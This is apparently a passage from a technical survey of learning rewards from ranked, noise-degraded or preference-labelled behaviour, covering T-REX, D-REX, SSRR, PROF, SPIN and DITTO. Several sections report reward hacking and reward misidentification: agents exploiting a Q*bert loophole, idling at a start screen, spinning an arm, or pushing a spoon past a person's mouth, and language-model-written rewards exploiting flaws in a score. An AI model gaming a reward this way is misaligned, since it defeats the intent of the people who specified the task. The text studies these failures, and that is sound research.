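The most revealing test of a candidate reward compares the agent's policy with the policy that would be optimal under that reward. If the optimal policy doesn't score higher than the agent's under the candidate reward, no other policy will, so comparisons with the agent's policy can't rule the candidate out. In the Cournot game, doubling the firm's response to costs gives the optimal policy for $c = 0.4$, which is why that comparison was so effective.

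*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) grades rewards by the size of this difference. A reward is more compatible with the agent's behaviour the closer the agent's policy comes to the best possible return under that reward. The measure doesn't depend on a list of altered policies, so no important one can be left out, but it requires finding the best policy for each candidate reward. The zero reward still gets a perfect grade, because every policy is optimal under it.

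An observer can also use this idea to build a list of comparisons. They choose a reward that fits the comparisons so far, find its optimal policy, add that policy to the list, and repeat. Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning algorithm generates its comparison policies this way. Each new policy tests for a mistake that the observer would currently make, whereas hundreds of random changes may all test for the same one.

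The best size for a change depends on how accurately the observer can calculate its effects. In the robot speed example, an observer could compare speed 3 with a slightly higher speed and a slightly lower one. The table shows what these comparisons imply about the value of a minute, in units of battery, when the true value is 2. In the last column, the observer allows for an error of 0.03 units of battery in each comparison.

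| Change in speed | Value of a minute, exact calculation | Value of a minute, possible error of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 to 3.11 | 1.10 to 3.12 |
| 0.1 | 1.90 to 2.10 | 1.80 to 2.20 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 to 2.01 | 0.99 to 3.01 |

With exact calculations, smaller changes are always better. But making the change ten times smaller makes the robot's loss about a hundred times smaller, from 0.03 units of battery for a change of 0.1 to 0.0003 for a change of 0.01. Once the possible error is much larger than the loss, we learn little from the comparison. In this example, the best size makes the loss about equal to the possible error.

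Comparisons with small changes are also reliable only if the agent is very close to optimal. Suppose the robot drives at 3.1 out of habit when 3 would be better. An observer who assumes that 3.1 beats 3 will conclude that a minute is worth at least 2.10 units of battery, which rules out the true value of 2. Comparing 3.1 with a speed of 2 would give a much looser but correct bound.

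## How do ranking-based methods learn a reward from degraded behaviour?

Economists who compare altered policies usually estimate a few costs and know in advance which features matter. Machine-learning researchers have mostly added random noise to behaviour, generated thousands of comparisons, and trained a neural network to find a reward that fits them. The network can take a robot's joint angles or a video game's pixels directly as input, so nobody has to list the features first. But a flexible network can fit the same comparisons with many different rewards, including some that have little to do with the task.

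The approach grew out of maximum entropy IRL, which assumes that an agent produces a run $\tau$ with probability

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{w \cdot \mu(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{w \cdot \mu(\tau')}}$$

where $\mu(\tau)$ lists the feature counts of that run. The learner looks for weights $w$ that make the demonstrated runs as probable as possible. But the sum covers every possible run, and a robot with four moves at each corner has over a million different runs of only ten moves. As Brown and colleagues recount in the D-REX paper, two groups estimated the sum from a sample. Boularias, Kober and Peters used uniformly random runs in 2011, and Kalakrishnan and colleagues used slightly altered runs in 2013. In both methods, the demonstrations become more probable only if their returns rise relative to the sampled runs, which therefore serve as bad examples. Both methods need a list of features, and neither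 uses the fact that some bad examples are worse than others.

### T-REX: learning from ranked runs

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, start from a ranking of runs from worst to best. Their method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), trains a network $\hat r_\theta$ that gives each state a reward. The predicted return of a run is the sum over its states, $\hat J_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} \hat r_\theta(s)$. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

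$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log \frac{e^{\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat J_\theta(\tau_i)} + e^{\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)}}$$

where $\tau_i \prec \tau_j$ means that $\tau_j$ ranks higher. The fraction is Luce's rule with $\beta = 1$. If the network predicts 2 for the better run and 3 for the worse one, the pair adds 1.31 to the loss. Swapping the predictions reduces this to 0.31, and a lead of 5 for the better run reduces it to 0.007. This is an ordinary classification problem, so the learner doesn't need to know how the environment works or compute an optimal policy for each candidate reward. Afterwards, standard reinforcement learning finds a policy with a high return under the learned reward.

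The aim of ranking-based methods is to outperform the demonstrator. Most IRL methods infer a reward that makes the demonstrations close to optimal, but a reward can be learned from a ranking even if the best demonstration is mediocre. For example, if runs of 10, 20 and 30 metres are ranked from worst to best, a reward for distance fits the ranking and implies that 100 metres would be better.

T-REX gets many training pairs from a few runs by cutting them into snippets. For most of the Atari games tested, 12 runs supplied 6,000 pairs of snippets. Each snippet took the rank of its run, which mislabelled some pairs because a good run can contain a bad stretch. T-REX also required the snippet from the better run to start no earlier than the one from the worse run. This improved the results, but it favours rewards that simply rise as a game goes on.

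The demonstrations came from an agent at different points in its training and were ranked by their true scores. T-REX's policy beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games and more than doubled the best demonstration's score in four. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, but 0 in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Pong it lost by a slightly smaller margin than the best demonstration, but the learned reward was highest for long games without a clear winner.

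The ranking doesn't have to be perfect. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, T-REX still worked when about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Paid workers who watched videos of the Atari games ranked between 63% and 88% of the pairs correctly, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In the robot tasks, Brown and colleagues also tried ranking runs by when the learner produced them, assuming that later runs are better. This mostly worked about as well as the true ranking. Ranking by time requires much less knowledge of how the agent learns than the gradient-based method of Ramponi and colleagues does.

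### D-REX: making the ranking with noise

T-REX still needs somebody to rank the runs, or a record of the agent's progress. D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), published later in 2019, starts from unranked demonstrations and creates the ranking itself:

1. Train a copy of the agent's policy to predict the agent's action in each recorded state. This is called *behavioural cloning*.
2. Choose a list of noise levels, each giving the copy's probability of a random action.
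3. Record several runs at each level.
4. Label every run from a lower noise level as better than every run from a higher one.
5. Train a reward network on these pairs with the T-REX loss.
6. Use reinforcement learning to find a policy with a high return under the learned reward.

Step 4 assumes that the less noisy run in each pair is better, which is a stronger assumption than that noise lowers the average return. A lucky noisy run can still beat an unlucky clean one, making the label wrong. In the robot tasks, Brown and colleagues reduced such errors by dropping pairs of noisy runs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3.

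They tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, with demonstrations from partly trained agents. Each robot task had one demonstration of 1,000 steps, 20 noise levels from 0 to 0.95, and five runs per level. Each game had 10 demonstrations, noise levels of 0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and 20 runs per level. For every task, they trained policies from three random seeds and reported the best policy's average performance over 20 runs. The last column of the table shows a control experiment for the games, in which the agent received a reward of 1 for every step it survived.

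| Task | Best demonstration | Cloned policy | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | −116 | 973 | – |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

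D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. These results are the best of three seeds, which overstates what an observer could achieve, since an observer wouldn't have the true score needed to pick the best seed. On Hopper, its score varied widely from run to run, with a standard deviation of 1,574, and GAIL, an existing imitation method, did better, with 2,700.

The control experiment was necessary because D-REX converted the network's output in the games to a number between 0 and 1 before training the policy. Every extra step therefore earned some reward, whatever the network had learned. Training on a constant reward for each step was enough to beat the best demonstration in three of the seven games. Rewarding survival also accounts for much of the score in Q*bert, where D-REX's policy exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The clearest evidence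 that D-REX learned more than a survival bonus comes from Enduro and Seaquest. An agent can survive indefinitely in these games by doing nothing, so agents trained on the constant reward scored almost no points.

D-REX needed extra information to avoid the same problem, because some agents sat at the start screen and collected small rewards instead of playing. Brown and colleagues therefore added four runs per game in which the agent did nothing, and ranked them below all the others. This ranking didn't come from the demonstrations, and the researchers acknowledge that doing nothing could be the best policy in a very risky task.

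The exception was Pong, where D-REX did worse than the cloned policy and even the survival bonus. The T-REX result suggests that D-REX may have learned to reward long games. A player who misses every ball loses quickly, so among weak players, longer games are usually better ones. But a very strong player also finishes quickly, by winning every point. A reward for long games could therefore fit the ranking of noisy runs and still discourage winning.

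### How much does each level of noise hurt?

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Suppose there are three runs, with noise levels of 0%, 50% and 100% and predicted returns of $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. The part of the loss that depends on the middle run is

$$\log\big(1 + e^{r_2 - r_1}\big) + \log\big(1 + e^{r_3 - r_2}\big)$$

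For given values of $r_1$ and $r_3$, this is smallest when $r_2$ is exactly halfway between them. The same is true even if the middle run has only 1% noise, which usually does hardly any harm.

The orderings only require $r_2$ to lie between $r_1$ and $r_3$, so the halfway point comes entirely from the choice of loss. The proof also assumes that the three returns can take any value. But the network assigns rewards to states, and a run with 1% noise passes through nearly the same states as a clean one. It would be hard for the network to give the two runs very different returns, so the distortion is probably milder than the theorem implies.

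To see what noise really does, Chen and colleagues added it to well-trained agents in five Atari games and five robot tasks. Performance followed an S-shaped curve,

$$\sigma(\eta) = \frac{c}{1 + e^{-k(\eta - x_0)}} + y_0$$

where $\eta$ is the noise level and the other four numbers depend on the task and the policy. The curve explained 99.6% of the variation on average, against 81% under D-REX's assumption. For example, with $c = 1000$, $k = -10$, $x_0 = 0.4$ and $y_0 = 0$, the return is 982 without noise, 980 with 1% noise, 269 with 50% and about 2 with 100%. The halfway rule would give 492 for both intermediate levels.

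Their method, *self-supervised reward regression* (SSRR), has to estimate this curve without knowing the true reward. It first uses adversarial IRL, which trains a reward to tell the demonstrations from a policy's runs while the policy learns to make this harder. SSRR then adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with this first reward, and fits the S-shaped curve to the scores. Finally, it trains a second reward whose total over each run should match the curve at that run's noise level:

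$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSRR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\Big(\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t) - \sigma(\eta_\tau)\Big)^2\Big]$$

The first reward can be unreliable for runs unlike those of the policy it was trained with, so Chen and colleagues also add noise during the adversarial training. The table shows how closely the learned returns correlated with the true returns in three robot tasks.

| Task | SSRR | D-REX's loss on the same runs | Original D-REX |
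|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.941 | 0.860 | 0.845 |
| Hopper | 0.940 | 0.880 | −0.023 |
| Ant | 0.970 | 0.199 | 0.621 |

Better runs explain most of the improvement in Hopper. The D-REX loss reached 0.880 there on the new runs. On runs from a cloned policy, SSRR's loss did no better than D-REX. In Ant, however, the fitted curve made a very large difference.

SSRR also produced better policies than D-REX, with returns of 2,853, 3,298 and 3,944 in the three tasks, compared with 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185. For both methods, the experimenters trained five rewards and used the one that correlated best with the true reward, which again an observer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't do. They also used SSRR to teach a real robot arm a topspin shot in table tennis from five human-guided strokes. The arm succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 20% for adversarial IRL alone, and its successful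 shots were 32% faster than the demonstrations.

The fitted curve shows how much better one policy is than another, which an ordering does not. But the curve is based on the first reward, which adversarial IRL inferred from the demonstrations alone. If performance measured by that reward drops too quickly or too slowly, the curve will be wrong as well.

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) question the use of random noise at all in a follow-up, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*. Noise does little harm while a robot is idle. Random behaviour also isn't the worst possible behaviour. A robot cheetah that moves at random stays roughly where it is, but it could also run backwards. They therefore produced worse policies by giving the learner fewer demonstrations, a smaller network, or a stronger penalty that pushes the network's weights towards zero.

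The penalty worked very well in HalfCheetah, where the learned reward had a correlation of 0.996 with the true one and the resulting policy had a return of 8,022, almost three times SSRR's. In Ant, all three variants produced policies with returns of about 950, below the demonstrations' average of 1,298. One reason may be that handicaps don't reliably make a policy worse. Chen and colleagues found that penalties of 1 and 100 both gave good policies, while a penalty of 10 gave random behaviour, so the assumed ranking was wrong. But the variant with fewer demonstrations also failed in Ant, even though its learned reward had a correlation of 0.941 with the true one on recorded runs, so a high correlation on those runs doesn't guarantee a good policy.

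### Rewards that detect noise

D-REX's labels depend only on the noise level, so a network that detects noise can label every pair correctly without learning anything about the task. For example, random turns make a delivery robot's driving jerky, so a reward for smooth driving would fit all the labels. A robot that maximised this reward might drive in a straight line and never make a delivery. Basing the reward on states rather than actions doesn't prevent this, because jerky movement is often detectable from the state. In the Atari games, for instance, the network's input is four successive frames, which together show movement.

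Comparing runs that differ in quality but contain no added noise can test for this, since a pure noise detector would rate them all the same. Brown and colleagues included runs from agents that had trained for longer than the demonstrator, and the predicted returns correlated fairly well with the true ones in most tasks. However, their plots combine these runs with the noisy ones, so noise detection could explain part of the correlation. They also mapped which parts of the screen affected the predictions. In Seaquest, the lowest predicted reward came one frame before a shark hit the player's submarine, which suggests that the network had learned something about the game.

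Even correct labels don't solve the problem. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) also created runs by adding noise to an expert policy, but they used the true reward to label the better run in each pair. They trained networks on 52,326 pairs and tested them on new runs of the same kind.

| Task | New pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
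|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an arm to a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in almost every recorded run. Moving further in that direction was therefore correlated with better feeding, and the learned reward kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and went behind the person's head. In the arm task, the joints happened to move slightly faster in good runs, so the policy folded the arm and spun it at high speed. In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failed policy than for a successful one, which shows that the failures came from the reward rather than the policy search.

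*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls such errors *reward confusion*. Agents that train on the correct reward can make the same kind of error. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of fetching the coin.

The comparisons failed to rule out these rewards because noise rarely produces purposeful bad behaviour. An arm that moves at random almost never spins steadily at high speed, so no pair shows that spinning is bad. Adding runs with the same kind of noise may not help much. Success in the feeding task rose from 6% to 60% as the number of pairs grew from 780 to 52,326, but success in the scratching task never exceeded about 1%.

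Other remedies had mixed results. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped greatly in the arm task, but the misleading input in the feeding task was the spoon's position, which couldn't be removed because the reward depends on it. A larger network matched the true reward more closely on the recorded runs but less closely on the states that the new policy visited. Tien and colleagues also penalised policies for straying from the recorded behaviour, but this made performance worse.

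A more promising approach is to add the failed policy to the comparisons, as in the previous section's method of testing each candidate reward with its own optimal policy. An observer who is confident that the agent's usual behaviour is better than spinning can label the new runs as worse and train again. But the noise level can't be the basis for this confidence, because the spinning policy isn't a noisier version of the agent's policy.

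Noise doesn't seem to be a particularly bad source of runs. Tien and colleagues compared noisy runs with runs from different stages of an agent's training and found that the noisy ones worked as well or better. They also found one task, HalfCheetah, where the learned reward agreed fairly well with the true one, given enough data. HalfCheetah is a standard test for D-REX and SSRR, but its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, so success there is weak evidence that these methods can recover more complicated objectives.

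### Noisy copies and language models

More recent work uses noise alongside other information about the goal. Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, have a language model write reward functions as computer code and use noisy copies of an expert's run to choose between them. The model receives a description of the task and writes five candidates. Each candidate then gets a *dominance score*,

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[R(\tau_i) \leq \lambda] + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}[R(\tilde\tau_h) < \lambda]\Big)$$

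Here $\lambda$ is the expert run's return plus a 1% tolerance, the $\tau_i$ are recorded runs of unknown quality, and the $\tilde\tau_h$ are 10,000 noisy copies of the expert run. The score is the average of the share of recorded runs and the share of noisy copies whose returns don't exceed $\lambda$. The language model then compares the best and worst candidates, writes improved versions of the best one, and scores those too.

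PROF adds small random numbers to the recorded observations and actions instead of running a noisy policy, so the altered copies can contain physically impossible movements. A reward could therefore score well by penalising these, without measuring progress on the task.

Even a reward that measures nothing can get a perfect score. Suppose every run lasts 1,000 steps and the reward is 1 per step. The expert run has a return of 1,000, so $\lambda$ is 1,010. All the other runs and noisy copies also have a return of 1,000, so they all fall below the threshold and the score is 1. This doesn't ruin PROF in practice because the language model is given a description of the goal, such as making the cheetah run forward as fast as possible. The comparisons help to reject badly written rewards for a known goal, but they would be a poor way to discover what the goal is.

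On nine sets of recorded robot movements, policies trained with PROF's rewards scored 725 in total, compared with 713 for the best competing method and 692 for the same learning algorithm with the true rewards. Performance peaked after one round of rewriting in these tasks and after two in a set of mazes, then got worse with further rounds. Sun and colleagues suggest that later versions may exploit flaws in the score, which is plausible because a perfect score is easy to get.

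Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *NoisyGRPO*, apply the assumption that noise lowers quality to models that answer questions about images. During training, the model answers each question four times, and each time the image has a different random amount of noise, $n$, between 0 (clear) and 1 (almost pure noise). The method treats $1 - n$ as a first guess at the quality of the answer and combines it with a reward for correctness and format. It first rescales both to have the same average and spread. The weight on the guess is

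$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + \dfrac{0.01}{0.01 + v}}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the rewards among the four answers. If all four rewards are the same, the weight is only 9%. If two answers are right and two are wrong, it is 72%, and the noise level can then outweigh correctness. Suppose the noise levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and only the second and fourth answers are right. The wrong answer from the clearest image gets a combined score of +0.64, and the right answer from the noisiest image gets −0.64, so training encourages the wrong answer and discourages the right one.

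The method nevertheless improved results overall. It raised the score of a model with 3 billion parameters from 55.4 to 58.2 on MMStar, a general test of image understanding, while the same training without noise lowered the score to 54.5. Qiu and colleagues chose their settings using MMStar, which may exaggerate the gain, but on a separate test of reasoning, the model trained with noise also did better than the one trained without it.

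The exception was questions about an image's general content, where both model sizes tested scored slightly lower than their untrained versions. A blurred photograph of a beach still looks like a beach, so the noise may hardly affect the answer. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the noise level is a misleading guide to quality in such cases and can bias the training.

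## How does this compare with learning from preference labels?

NoisyGRPO uses the amount of noise in an image in place of a judgement that a person could make by reading the answers. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person compares two pieces of behaviour and says which is better, and the learner looks for a reward that agrees with those judgements.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this work for tasks as complex as Atari games. Their method runs three processes at once:

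1. A policy acts in the environment and learns to maximise the reward that a neural network currently predicts.
2. People watch pairs of clips of this behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and say which clip they prefer. They can also call the clips equally good or impossible to compare.
3. The reward network trains on all the labels collected so far.

Christiano and colleagues use a loss that applies the Bradley–Terry rule to the total predicted reward of each clip, and T-REX later used almost the same one. One difference is that Christiano and colleagues assume people answer at random 10% of the time. If the network predicts that a clip wins with probability $P$, the probability of a label in its favour is $0.9P + 0.05$. Every label then has a probability of at least 5%, so it adds at most 3.0 to the loss. Without this allowance, a label that contradicts a predicted lead of 10 in total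 reward would add 10, and the network might distort the reward to fit one person's mistake.

With 700 labels per task, the policies nearly matched ones trained on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. Results were more mixed in seven Atari games, with 5,500 labels per game. In Enduro, a racing game, human labels worked better than the true reward because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. In Q\*bert, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 labels, which took less than an hour to collect.

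### Labels and policy orderings

| | Preference labels | Policy orderings |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | A person watching the behaviour | The agent, or an observer who assumes the answer |
| What they compare | Two clips | The expected returns of two policies |
| Typical error | Scattered mistakes | One false assumption behind every comparison |
| Cost of a comparison | 3–5 seconds of someone's time | Computing time |

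The reward describes the values of whoever judges the comparisons. The backflip labels describe what the researchers wanted the robot to do, and would not help us work out what the robot was trying to do before. Someone else's preferences are evidence about an agent's values only if that person knows the agent's objective.

The difference between clips and expected returns matters when outcomes depend on luck. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, compares a safe option worth 0 with a gamble that returns 1 with 90% probability and −20 otherwise. Suppose the gamble is a delivery robot's shortcut and the safe option is the main road. The shortcut is worth −1.1 on average, so the robot should take the road. But a person who compares one random day on each route will prefer the shortcut nine times out of ten. If their labels contain no errors, we learn only that the road is worse than a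 good day on the shortcut and better than a bad one.

We can learn more from the robot's own ranking of the two policies. If a good day is worth 1 and a bad day is worth $L$, ranking the road higher implies $0 \geq 0.9 + 0.1L$, so $L$ is at most $-9$. D-REX loses this advantage because it turns a ranking of policies into labels for individual runs.

Labeling errors average out when they are independent. If 25 people each label a comparison correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 2,700 comparisons. By contrast, D-REX's 100 runs per robot task form 4,750 pairs with different noise levels, and all their labels depend on the same assumption, that more noise makes the agent perform worse. If random actions help the agent, adding more pairs makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. People can share a mistake too, as may have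 happened with the confusing clips of Q\*bert.

The effect of labeling errors also depends on which comparisons people get wrong. Yu simulated such errors in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, by reversing about a quarter of the labels. The final score fell from 262 to 70 when the reversals were spread evenly, but only to 258 when they were concentrated on near-ties. Under Luce's rule, people should make most of their errors on near-ties, where they do less harm.

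Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Policy orderings avoid the cost of labeling, but thousands of them can carry little more information than one, as the earlier examples with noise showed.

### Do people judge by reward or by regret?

Christiano and colleagues assume that people prefer the clip with more reward in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by a clip's *regret*, which for an environment without randomness is

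$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best return available from state $s$.

Suppose a robot is five steps from its customer and loses 1 point per step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the customer, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a person who judges by reward is indifferent. The regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$ for the first clip and $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$ for the second. With $\beta = 1$, a person who judges by regret prefers the first clip 98% of the time.

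This changes what a label means. In the general version of the formula, the regret of a single action is $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, the value lost by deviating from an optimal policy for one step. So if people judge by regret, preferring an optimal action to another action in the same state gives the same inequality as ranking an optimal policy above its one-step deviation. If they judge by reward, the label reflects only what happened during the clip.

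Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels based on regret identify a reward with the right optimal policies. Labels based on reward can fail to do so, even when people make errors that follow Luce's rule. For example, adding 2 to the robot's reward of −1 per step makes it +1. Two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so no label changes, but the robot now does best by never arriving. Skalse and colleagues' result that comparisons of parts of runs leave no ambiguity about the reward doesn't apply here, because detecting the shift requires clips of different lengths.

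Knox and colleagues studied how people judge by teaching 50 people the rules and rewards of a delivery game and collecting 1,812 preferences from them. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the reward model, against 0.69 for guessing, which corresponds to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%. The regret model predicted the choices better, but neither model predicted them well. Both models led to near-optimal policies with about 180 labels or more, and the regret model did so more often with about 90 or fewer. However, the regret model requires more computation, because the learner has to estimate the best available return under each candidate reward.

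*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the learner treats their labels as being about reward. The learner then uses each step's negated regret as its reward. Without randomness, this equals $r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$, the true reward plus potential-based shaping, so the optimal policies stay the same in the same environment. But if the environment changes and the learner has attached these scores to actions, an action that used to be optimal may keep the highest possible score, 0, even though it no longer leads anywhere, as in the earlier example of the blocked street.

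Researchers can also try to make people's answers fit the preference model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests three ways to do this: showing people extra measurements for each clip, training them beforehand, and changing the wording of the question.

### Preferring demonstrations to the model's own answers

Some methods combine human input with assumed orderings. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes how Ibarz and colleagues extended Christiano and colleagues' method in 2018 by assuming that a person's run is always better than the agent's. Researchers later used the same assumption to train language models.

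Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, call their version SPIN. It starts with a model that has already trained on example answers. In each round, the current model $p_{\theta_t}$ writes its own answer $y'$ to every prompt $x$, and a new model $p_\theta$ learns to prefer the example answer $y$:

$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-z}\right)\right], \qquad z = \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y' \mid x)}$$

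The loss starts at 0.69, because the new model is a copy of the old one. With $\lambda = 1$, it falls to 0.22 if the probability of the example answer doubles and that of the model's own answer halves. The formula has the same form as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward network, but SPIN doesn't require anyone to label anything.

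SPIN used 50,000 prompts to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six tests from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds. After two rounds, the model already scored higher than a version of the same model trained with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4.

However, SPIN's implied reward measures how typical an answer is of the examples rather than how good it is. Suppose the examples contain answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, while the model gives each half the time. With $\lambda = 1$, the ideal new model copies the 80–20 split, and the implied rewards are $\log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$ for A and $\log(0.2/0.5) = -0.92$ for B. In the next round, the model already matches the examples, so both rewards are zero. An observer who read these final rewards as the values of whoever wrote the examples would conclude that the writer was indifferent between A and B.

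Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the examples limit how good a model trained with SPIN can become. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) shows that SPIN is a form of imitation learning, so repeating it can't improve a model indefinitely. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) likewise describes its target as a policy at the level of the demonstrations.

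Assuming that the example is always better causes errors when several answers are equally good. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) describes this problem in spreadsheet formulas. If the example is SUM(A1:A5), SPIN penalises a model for adding the five cells individually, even though the result is the same. *FormulaSPIN* therefore runs the formulas to distinguish real errors from differences in style.

In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that SPIN's average score on ten tests peaked at 41.1 in the third round and fell to 40.6 by the fifth. They attribute the drop to the shrinking difference between the examples and the model's answers, which leaves less to learn from. Their version adds comparisons that assume the current model's answers are better than the original model's, and it no longer measures rewards relative to the previous model. Its score rose in every round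 and reached 43.5. Without the added comparisons, it reached only 41.8.

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, which uses fewer than ten examples from one person to teach a model that person's writing style. DITTO assumes that the person's examples rank above all the model's answers, and that answers from each version of the model rank above those from earlier versions.

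In each training batch, 70% of the comparisons are between the examples and the current version of the model, 20% are between the examples and earlier versions, and 10% are between different versions. Comparisons between versions rely on the model improving over time, as T-REX's rankings by time do. The loss is DPO's, measured against a fixed copy of the model from the start of training.

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on 20 writers, with seven examples each, and asked GPT-4 which of two texts sounded more like the writer. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons, against 65% for ordinary training on the same examples and 57% for SPIN. In a separate study, 16 people wrote example emails and then compared new ones without knowing which method had produced them. They chose DITTO's emails in 69% of comparisons. In one set of tests, removing the comparisons between versions lowered DITTO's win rate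 only from 70% to 68%. Updating the fixed copy in every round, as SPIN does, lowered it to 46%.

These orderings reverse the roles in the original problem, where the observer assumes that the robot's own behaviour is better than the perturbed versions and uses the comparisons to infer the robot's values. SPIN and DITTO assume that the model's own behaviour is worse than the examples, so their comparisons reflect the habits of whoever wrote the examples, not what the model valued before training. SPIN's experiments used dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, so those habits were mostly another AI system's. DITTO's participants often started from a GPT-4 draft and changed nearly half of it, and training treated the parts they left alone as their preferences too.

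### Learning from comparisons alone

Yu's method learns a policy from comparisons without fitting a reward. It starts eight runs from the same state and, at chosen times, compares every pair of unfinished runs by what happens from then on. An action earns credit according to how often its run wins. If the run beats five of the other seven and loses to two, the credit is (5 − 2)/7 ≈ 0.43.

Yu proves that, on average, this training favours actions that win more often against the policy's other runs. In the shortcut example, the robot would therefore learn to take the shortcut despite its lower average return. A narrow win also earns the same credit as a large one. The method is useful for training, but it doesn't produce a reward function that an observer could inspect.

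In most of the experiments, a program generated the comparisons from the true reward. In LunarLander, learning from comparisons alone gave a final score of 262, compared with 235 for a standard algorithm that saw the true reward and 205 for one that fitted a reward network to the same comparisons. In HalfCheetah, learning from comparisons alone scored lowest, at 1,481, compared with 2,371 with the reward network and 4,488 with the true reward.

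Yu also used a language model as the judge, in a version of LunarLander where the spacecraft had to land on the left half of the pad. The judge learned of this requirement from a written instruction. In all five training runs, almost every attempt that didn't crash ended on the left. But only 27% of attempts landed, compared with 92% when the comparisons had no errors. Nearly all attempts crash early in training, and the judge did little better than chance at telling which of two similar crashes was worse.

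### When are a few human labels worth more?

A comparison is informative only if the remaining candidate rewards disagree about it. In the feeding task that Tien and colleagues studied, the learner should have rewarded bringing the spoon to the mouth, but came to reward moving it forward. If both rewards rank every noisy run in the same order, 52,326 comparisons between such runs leave the two equally likely. But the rewards disagree about whether a clip where the spoon stops at the mouth is better than one where it continues behind the head. If people judge this pair correctly 80% of the time, one label in favor of the first clip raises the probability of the correct reward from 50% to 80%, and three such independent labels raise it to 98%.

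Someone has to find that second clip, and it may not exist until a policy has trained on the wrong reward, so Christiano and colleagues collected labels throughout training. When they used only labels from the beginning, a policy in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. They also trained several reward networks and asked people about the clips where the networks' predictions differed most. These differences don't reveal a mistake that all the networks share, and choosing clips this way made performance worse in some tasks.

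Spreading labels too thinly across steps can also hurt performance. In HalfCheetah, Yu's method kept 99% of its performance when it compared all the runs at every tenth step, which used about 10% of the labels. It kept only 81% when it compared one random pair per run at every step, even though this used about 15% of the labels.

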